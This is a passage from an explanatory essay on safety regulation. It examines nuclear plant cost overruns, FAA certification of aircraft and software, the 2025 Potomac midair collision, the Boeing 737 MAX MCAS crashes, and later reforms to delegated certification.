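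The dates do not fit. By the end of September 1974, utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. That was before the NRC existed. Utilities had expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly, and it didn't. Inflation and high interest rates made things worse, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Promise Fades* explains, because a nuclear plant needs so much money before it earns any. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, points out that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Forty per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, he notes in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*

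This shows that neither the NRC nor the accident started the decline. Regulation in general could still have contributed, because the Atomic Energy Commission had also been making safety rules, and Time lists tighter regulation among the reasons the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled.

The critics have stronger evidence about the plants that utilities did build. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Construction costs, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some later plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that the increase was an American problem. About a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time of Three Mile Island,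 and the cost of those plants soared, while other countries kept building. Costs rose more modestly in France, according to the version of Pielke's analysis published by AEI, a Washington think tank.

If the French could build reactors without such an increase, nuclear technology alone can't explain it. But in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse the Breakthrough Institute's researchers of using data selectively, ignoring problems with the French figures and wrongly leaving out interest.

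Interest makes a large difference when construction is slow. Suppose a utility borrows the same amount at the end of each year at 10 per cent interest and repays nothing until the plant is finished. Its debt, as a multiple of the amount borrowed over T years, is

(1.1ᵀ − 1) ÷ 0.1T

Interest adds about 22 per cent to the cost of the plant that takes five years to build and about doubles the cost of the one that takes 14. Including interest makes delay look more expensive, which counts against the regulators if they caused the delay.

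How much safety regulations contributed to cost overruns at US nuclear plants is uncertain. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined 50 years of US data. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, the paper found that changes in safety regulations could explain some of the excess cost. The paper also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although most people would expect builders to improve with practice.

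The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* agrees that it is hard to separate the effect of regulation from that of bad management and design decisions. Cato generally opposes regulation, yet it calls the cost-effectiveness of the nuclear rules unknown and accepts that some were based on experience, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned a room full of cables.

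More rules do not always mean more safety. The political scientist Wildavsky objects in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that regulators kept adding safety devices without considering how each would interact with the rest of the plant. His objection applies Perrow's worry about safeguards to the regulator. Delay can also cause deaths, because a utility whose reactor is late or cancelled may burn coal instead, and people breathe the smoke. The public will blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved but probably not for those deaths, so the regulator has a reason to be too cautious.

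According to Cato, the worst delays came when regulators changed the requirements during construction and builders had to redo finished work. Regulators could avoid much of this delay by applying new rules only to new designs unless the danger is serious, though this would leave some known weaknesses in plants already under construction.

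## How does aviation regulation work?

Manufacturers, airlines and pilots in the United States all answer to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves each of them separately and can order repairs to aircraft already in service. Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, works to largely the same design rules. Other bodies investigate accidents and collect confidential reports. In Leveson's terms, these arrangements are control loops, each with its own power and its own feedback:

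| What the loop covers | Controller | Power | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | FAA | Grants or refuses a type certificate | Safety analyses, ground and flight tests |
| Production | FAA | Grants or suspends approval to build the type | Factory audits, inspections, defect reports |
| Airline | FAA | Grants, limits or withdraws an operating certificate | Inspections, maintenance records, the airline's safety data |
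| Crew | FAA and the airline | Licences, medical certificates, removal from duty | Tests, simulator checks, medical examinations |
| Aircraft in service | FAA | Binding orders to inspect, repair or stop flying | Fault reports from airlines and manufacturers |
| Air traffic | FAA | Sets routes and procedures, instructs pilots | Radar, reports of close calls |
| Accidents | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Recommendations only | Wreckage, flight recorders, interviews |
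| Confidential reports | NASA and others | Warnings only | Accounts from pilots, controllers and mechanics |

### From the drawing board to the cockpit

A manufacturer needs a type certificate before airlines can fly its new design. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the procedure. The FAA consults the manufacturer and decides which rules apply, adding special conditions where necessary. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft complies. The manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegation.

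The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions. In one incident Rushby cites, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made the slats retract during takeoff. Slats are panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speeds, so retracting them reduced the lift available for takeoff.

Production needs its own approval because a factory may depart from the approved design. The airline then needs a certificate to operate, and it must run a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the measures work. This leaves most of the daily responsibility for safety with the company, as Leveson recommends, while the FAA checks that the company meets it.

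Some faults appear only after years of flying. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair their aircraft by a set date or, in some cases, to stop flying them immediately. Without this power, a fault missed in the original approval would stay in the fleet until the aircraft were retired.

### Investigators and confidential reports

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and determines its probable cause. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. Investigators can therefore blame the FAA without answering to the officials who oversee it. But the NTSB can't change rules or ground aircraft. It makes recommendations, publishes the recipients' replies and rates them as acceptable or unacceptable.

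Companies cooperate unusually closely with investigators. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, notes that accident reports routinely print data from flight recorders, even when a manufacturer might prefer to keep them private. Manufacturers accept this because the whole industry would lose passengers if a second crash had the same cause. US law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes candour less risky.

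Fatal accidents are now so rare that investigators can't rely on them alone to find new dangers. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Airlines and air traffic control have similar programmes. In all of these programmes, regulators or employers give up some punishment in exchange for information, which works only if people trust them to keep their promise.

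### One in a billion

FAA rules require failures with worse effects to be less likely. The worst category is a catastrophic failure condition, which would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that engineers do not expect it to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. It also must not result from any single failure.

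FAA guidance translates "extremely improbable" into a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby gives two explanations of the figure. One starts with an imaginary fleet:

100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10 million flight hours

Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failure conditions. At a probability of one in a billion per hour, each of these 100 conditions has about a 1 in 100 chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

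The other explanation starts from the accident record of aircraft built before software became common. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Dividing that share among 100 failure conditions gives

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Both derivations depend on a round guess of 100 conditions. The imaginary fleet is also out of date, since manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft with the same flying hours per aircraft, 100 conditions that only just met the target would produce about 50 catastrophic failures. The figure is best understood as a convention that helps engineers compare designs, and the official guidance describes it as an aid to judgement.

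Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by testing. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/T

This bound falls to one in a billion only when T reaches three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to fly that long, and a thousand aircraft would need 342. Even if Rushby's imaginary fleet flew its whole life without a failure, the bound would still be 300 times too high. If engineers changed the software during this time, they could no longer simply add the earlier hours to the total.

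For hardware, engineers can test parts individually and combine the results in a fault tree if the parts fail independently. Redundant computers running the same program do not fail independently, because they share its errors. As McCormick and colleagues point out, even programs written by separate teams may fail together.

### What the software standard requires

Developers usually get software approved by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2012. It sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could do, and sets objectives for how developers write, review and test software at each level. It does not require a measured failure rate. Rushby counts 66 objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B. All of them apply to the most critical software, Level A, and 28 apply to Level D. People independent of the development team must do some of the checks. Developers must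 also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

For Level A, the tests must meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program releases the thrust reversers only if there is weight on the left wheels, there is weight on the right wheels and the pilot has selected reverse. There are eight possible combinations of these conditions, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. Ten conditions joined in the same way would have 1,024 combinations but need only 11 tests.

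Developers base the tests on the requirements, then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. If no test reaches a piece of code, the code may do something that no requirement calls for, or the requirements may be too vague.

However, the program could pass all four tests and still keep the reversers locked when an aircraft lands on the wheels of only one side, as happened in Moscow in 2012. The program would be doing what its requirements specified. DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements, and leaves whether those requirements are safe to a separate analysis. Rushby found that essentially all software failures in flight came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that the standard works well for what it covers and that most of the remaining danger lies outside it.

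### Why does it appear to work?

When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight control software played a central part, came later.) This good record puzzled him because the target for the aircraft is a failure rate, whereas DO-178B requires evidence that the software is correct, and more of it when a failure would be worse. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should lead to fewer failures per hour.

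His answer, which builds on work by other researchers, is to ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. More checking can reasonably raise our confidence in this. If the software is imperfect, it may still not fail on a given occasion, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Regulators can ask for evidence about the chance that software is imperfect or the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically ask for enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that good development made the chance of imperfection less than 1 in 10, testing would only have to show that it fails less than once in 100 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the standard would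 have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that the software standard DO-178B keeps failures to one in a billion flight hours. Several incidents involving faulty software occurred long before the software had flown that many hours, and he thinks the true failure rate may be one in ten million per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which might reduce the rate by a factor of 1,000. That leaves a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that software developed under DO-178B is imperfect. These figures are rough and partly subjective, but they suggest that the standard is credited with safety that comes from other sources, such as whole-aircraft testing.

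Rushby lists several other likely sources of aviation's safety. Investigators study accidents and incidents carefully, and their lessons go into later standards. Airliners resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow standards committee can keep up. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and aircraft manufacturers have traditionally supervised them closely. McCormick and colleagues likewise attribute much of the success to engineers who have spent their careers studying accidents. If these explanations are right, another industry could copy the standard exactly and not get the same results. Aviation could also become less safe if these conditions changed, and Rushby was already worried about software work moving to contractors with no tradition of safety.

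### The accident record

The fatal accident rate for airliners worldwide fell from about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 to under 0.4 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. The exact rate depends on which flights and accidents are counted. The International Air Transport Association, an airline industry group, put the average for 2014 to 2018 at 0.21 and counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about 0.17 per million. US airlines went more than nine years without a passenger death after a crash near Buffalo in February 2009.

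Technology explains part of the improvement, but its contribution is hard to separate from those of regulators and accident investigators. Rushby reports that half of all aviation deaths once came from accidents in which pilots who had lost track of their position flew working aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain have largely eliminated these accidents. Regulators required airlines to fit the systems, and investigators had spent years documenting the kind of crash they prevent.

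Comparing regions is more informative, because airlines worldwide fly much the same types of aircraft. IATA's fatal accident rate for 2014 to 2018 was 0.07 per million flights in Europe and 1.03 in Africa, about 15 times higher. The Congressional Research Service names lax oversight and poor crew performance as main causes of the high rates in Africa and parts of Asia. This is fairly good evidence that regulation and training matter, though poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and worse-equipped airports.

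The benefits of particular rules are harder to establish. After the Buffalo crash, Congress required most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, and the long period without passenger deaths followed. But both pilots in that crash already had more than 1,500 hours. The same law also changed training and rest rules, and any of those changes may have helped more.

The effect of liability on safety is even harder to isolate, because an airline also loses an aircraft and many of its customers after a crash. The threat of punishment can even do harm. Rushby warns that criminal prosecutions after accidents in some countries threaten the openness that investigators depend on.

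### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

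The helicopter was on Route 4, which passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter keeping to the river's east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out the investigators' analysis. They found no mechanical failure that contributed to the accident, and everyone involved was qualified. (The helicopter's transponder had faults, but these made no difference.)

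Several people had wrong process models. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that the published altitudes kept them clear of airliners. Investigators asked four airline pilots about the helicopter routes, and two did not know the routes existed. The Army had not made its crews aware of how far off their altimeters could be, and the collision occurred at about 278 feet.

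The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together and had up to 12 aircraft on his frequency. The helicopter crew told him twice they had the jet in sight, and he left it to them to avoid it. He also told them to pass behind the jet, but the crew did not hear this because someone in the helicopter was pressing the transmit button. The jet's collision warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact. It is designed not to give instructions to climb or descend when a landing aircraft is below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms.

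This fits Leveson's theory well, but the more important question for regulation is why the route was still there. There had been plenty of feedback about the danger. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 occasions when helicopters on Route 4 or a neighbouring route came within 500 feet of an aeroplane, but the FAA had not used the data to look for these before the accident. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near collision.

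Controllers at the airport recognised the danger. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior managers did not explain why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because the term was for places on the ground.

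The FAA's rules required a yearly review of the routes, but the agency could not produce a record of one. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so the only regulator supervising its controllers was another FAA office. The route therefore lacked the outside supervision that the FAA gives aircraft designs.

The Army had even less feedback. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they exceeded the maximum altitude. Its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area. Other helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in airliners. One that found out changed its procedures, which suggests that passing on the information would have reduced the danger.

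The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of the probable cause: placing the route so close to the approach, not reviewing it and not acting on the warnings. Bedford, the head of the FAA, has since conceded to senators that there were warning signals before the collision. As at Walkerton, someone had detected the danger but the people with the power to remove it did not act, though a single case does not show how often this happens.

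The FAA acted much faster after the collision. It removed the section of Route 4 from its charts six weeks later, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB. It has been slower with ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their positions but need not receive those of others. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In for some operators after a 2019 collision in Alaska, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. The collision with the helicopter happened two months later. According to the investigators' simulation, ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, giving them 40 more seconds to look for the helicopter, though they might still have hit it.

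In September 2026, the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). Bedford had said in July that the FAA could proceed on ADS-B In by itself but would prefer direction from Congress. By then, the Senate and House had passed competing bills. On 7 December 2026, nearly two years after the collision, congressional leaders announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In for civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. They expected to include it in a large package of year-end legislation (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*).

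## What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

Unlike the helicopter route over Washington, the Boeing 737 MAX had outside supervision, yet it entered service with a fatal flaw. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. In both crashes, software called MCAS responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

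Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries. The FAA commissioned the first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), for which a former head of the NTSB led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The second, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it, in much harsher language.

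### What MCAS did

The MAX is an update of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position, so the nose tended to rise at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Without some correction, the MAX might have failed the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. Boeing therefore added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

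At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS needed the larger limit because the force of the air on the tail falls with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser must move about four times as far to have the same effect. Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016.

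The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one of them. The FAA's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, but Boeing had classed a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", one category below catastrophic, which called for a probability of no more than one in ten million. The safety analysis reached this figure by multiplication:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

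The first number is the chance that the aircraft would be in a range of speeds and manoeuvres it seldom enters. Counting it allowed the system itself to fail a thousand times more often than the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this is not a standard way to show compliance. In both crashes, the false readings began during an ordinary departure.

The analysis also depended on quick reactions. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved

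4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Under the original limit, an activation would have ended after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new one it could last nine seconds, and MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign expanded the system. It also left the expansion out of the certification plans and preliminary safety assessment, so these documents described a less powerful system than the one Boeing sold.

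As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software's command would have been correct if its process model had been accurate. But here the model was wrong because of faulty sensor readings, so these accidents, like the Moscow landing, involved a component failure as well as an unsafe design.

### The pilots and the airlines

A CAST analysis of the crashes starts with the pilots, who are responsible for taking over when automation malfunctions. The Lion Air crew faced several warnings at once while the nose kept dropping, and they had little chance of working out what was malfunctioning because their manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display.

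The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The assumption came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. Airline pilots in a NASA study took much longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012, before the redesign, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

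Some commentators blamed the crews' skills. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The best evidence that better flying could have saved the aircraft comes from the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely. But on that flight a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit in addition to the normal crew of two, recognised the problem and told the others to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

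Even cutting power to the stabiliser motor did not fully solve the problem. If the crew did this before bringing the aircraft back into balance, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel.

Lion Air was responsible for maintaining the aircraft and passing information between crews, and did neither well. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and the photographs he supplied as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. The captain of the flight that landed safely recorded several warnings but not the use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not learn that the switches had worked. Boeing had also misinformed the airline. The manual it supplied in August 2018 described the disagreement alert as working,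 a year after Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft.

### Inside Boeing

Boeing's engineers had to make MCAS safe even when something else failed, but they treated pilots as a dependable safeguard. They also reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still applied, the kind of mistake that destroyed the Ariane 5.

Even so, some of them saw the danger. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, which is close to what happened.

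Boeing's hazard assessments already included uncommanded activation of MCAS, which an STPA analyst would probably have listed as the unsafe control action "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal." A better method might have exposed the weak assumptions about pilots, but the main difficulty was that nobody with the power to change the design acted on the warnings.

Managers should have made sure that someone did. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them formally reported to him.

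Boeing was under intense commercial pressure because Airbus was selling a competing aircraft, the A320neo. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a training requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

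This affected both the design and what Boeing told the FAA. Managers rejected a computed airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing discovered in 2017 that the disagreement alert was faulty, but put off the repair until 2020. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

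### The delegated unit

Some Boeing employees also had a duty to the FAA, which delegates work to them under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. They work in a separate unit within the company (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The unit had about 1,500 people in 2019.

In some respects these delegates understood MCAS better than the FAA did. One was the engineer who asked about a single sensor in 2015, and another raised the effect of faulty readings in 2016. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result. Not all of the delegates' conduct broke the rules, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and one had agreed to the plan to play down MCAS as a new function.

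The feedback channel was poor even for delegates who wanted to use it. Boeing instructed them in its procedures to try to resolve a problem within the unit before involving the FAA's engineers, and to submit a summary of any direct conversation with those engineers. In a company survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

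### The FAA and Congress

The FAA had both to decide whether the aircraft was safe and to supervise the delegates. Its office for Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, with two technical specialists for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. At first the FAA kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but it later delegated that too.

The FAA's process model was incomplete and out of date. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revised versions of documents for the previous 737, and kept important assumptions in internal papers. Hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the board that set training requirements knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly.

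The Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2020. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) quotes the finding that Boeing had not reported "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes. But according to Courthouse News, the inspector general also found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of changes that the agency's certification engineers did not. Some of the missing feedback had therefore reached the FAA but not those engineers.

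FAA managers were also under pressure, at least according to their staff. The House committee describes cases in which managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, telling pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, and let the MAX keep flying. This left pilots as the main safeguard. Four months later a second MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. HSToday reports that the inspector general found these steps consistent with the agency's usual process for assessing risk after an accident, which suggests that the process itself needed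 changing.

Congress oversees the FAA and sets the law under which the agency delegates. The most visible feedback, the accident record of US airlines, was excellent. But the inspector general was identifying problems with delegation while the FAA was certifying the MAX, and these warnings were less visible.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress drew different but overlapping lessons from the crashes. In a statement published by AJOT, a transport trade journal, two senior House Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions behind it needed review. The Democratic staff replied, in effect, that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and crash twice in five months, the whole system was flawed. The international reviewers also concluded that complying with every rule does not ensure safety, and that the FAA's process for updated aircraft did not adequately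 examine how the changes worked together.

### Is delegation itself unsafe?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that, with adequate engagement and oversight by the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest.

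If "adequate" oversight means enough to keep aircraft safe, nobody could prove the first judgement wrong. The practical question is whether 45 people can supervise 1,500, about 33 each, and still understand the design well enough to know where to look for problems.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the FAA could not quickly replace so many specialists. Some delegates noticed the danger in the MAX, which is a reason to keep them. Manufacturers can also influence work done inside the agency. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

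But hiring more FAA inspectors would not remove a delegate's fear of angering an employer. The international reviewers believed that MCAS would probably have been designed more safely if the FAA had been involved in certifying it, which is strong evidence that the agency delegated too much in this case.

Their general judgement is still the better one, provided the FAA examines a new or critical function before deciding who should check it. The FAA cannot rely on the manufacturer to say which functions are important. Delegates also need to be able to call the agency without asking their employer first.

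### What the 2020 law changed

Congress adopted parts of this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The agency must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. The law also gives the FAA a say in choosing delegates at the large manufacturers and forbids managers from interfering with delegates' work.

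The smaller MAX 7, which the FAA approved in August 2026, shows the difference in practice. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to the flight control software and the alerting system. The review took almost a decade, partly because of several technical problems.

Cockpit alerts were harder to settle. The FAA had exempted the MAX from needing a modern system that helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once, accepting Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 law required such a system on aircraft approved after a set deadline, and Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. In December 2022, Congress waived the deadline for both but required other improvements across the MAX fleet, as Air Freight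 News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two safety improvements. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft another way to check its sensors. The other lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings, which can be false and distracting. The deadlines for both are counted from the approval of the MAX 10, which came on 20 October 2026, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). From October 2027, new MAX aircraft must have both improvements to receive an airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash, no MAX may fly without them.

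The compromise spared Boeing a costly redesign and gave airlines one cockpit layout across the fleet, which has some safety value. But it meant that Congress relaxed its rule for the family of aircraft that had prompted the rule.

### The door plug

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel for a repair, but nobody had recorded this, so nothing prompted an inspection of the bolts. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated problems in how it documented the removal of parts.

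This was a failure in production, not design, and Boeing had received an early warning. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the programme's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality. He later suggested halting production. According to Pierson, who had seen such halts in the military, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing increased production instead.

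The accident also weakens the argument that delegation is the main problem. Since 2019, the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, which is the last approval before delivery, so it had approved the aircraft with the missing bolts. Taking this final check away from Boeing did not reveal a mistake made earlier and hidden behind a cabin wall.

The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In September 2025 it also sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The fines were about equal to the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft. Limiting how many aircraft a company can sell gives it a much stronger reason to improve than fines of this size.

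### Delegation to Boeing in 2026

The FAA kept Boeing's delegated unit but withdrew its power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of poor production quality. In May 2025 it renewed the unit's overall authorisation for three years. From that September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

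On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had reported comparable findings over eight months. This is reasonable evidence that Boeing's delegates were no more lenient than the FAA's inspectors at the final check. It does not show how many defects both groups missed, and a final check can miss a dangerous defect, as it did with the door plug. Moving inspectors to earlier stages should help catch such defects, if the FAA does move them.

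Production limits have also loosened, and the monthly limit had reached 47 by the summer (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

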